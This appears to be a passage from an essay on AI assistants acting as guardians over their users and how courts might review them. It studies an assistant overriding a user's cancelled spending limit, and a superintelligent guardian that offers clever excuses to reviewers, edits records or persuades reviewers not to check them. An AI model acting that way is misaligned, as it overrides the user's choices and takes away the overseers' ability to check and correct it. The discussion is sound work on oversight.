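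Consent answers much of the objection, but people can change their minds. Suppose the man asks his assistant to limit his spending and then cancels the limit at eleven at night. The assistant gives him little protection if it obeys immediately, but becomes his guardian if it never obeys. When he sets the limit, he could choose to have any cancellation take effect a day later, which would hold him to his earlier decision only briefly. Such a delay doesn't help people who never choose a setting, and the developer should not infer from their silence that they want the developer's idea of a good life.

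### When the reviewer knows less than the guardian

A court that reviews a superintelligent guardian may be unable to tell a good explanation from a clever excuse. Other AI systems could help as reviewers, especially if they came from different developers, but the judges in SpecEval made the same mistake about CPR.

A reviewer less clever than the guardian can still check many things. A judge can check whether the man agreed to a limit, whether the bank sent his payment, or whether the assistant's credential had expired, without understanding a forecast of his finances. Courts could grant only powers whose use can be checked against facts like these, and withhold powers that depend on trusting the guardian's reasons. This would rule out some good decisions that no human could verify.

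This answer fails if the guardian can alter the records or persuade the reviewer not to check them. The bank's copy of the man's instructions is good evidence only while the assistant cannot edit it. Courts and banks would therefore have to put such records out of an AI system's control before giving it a guardian's powers, because a guardian that already controlled the records could block the change.
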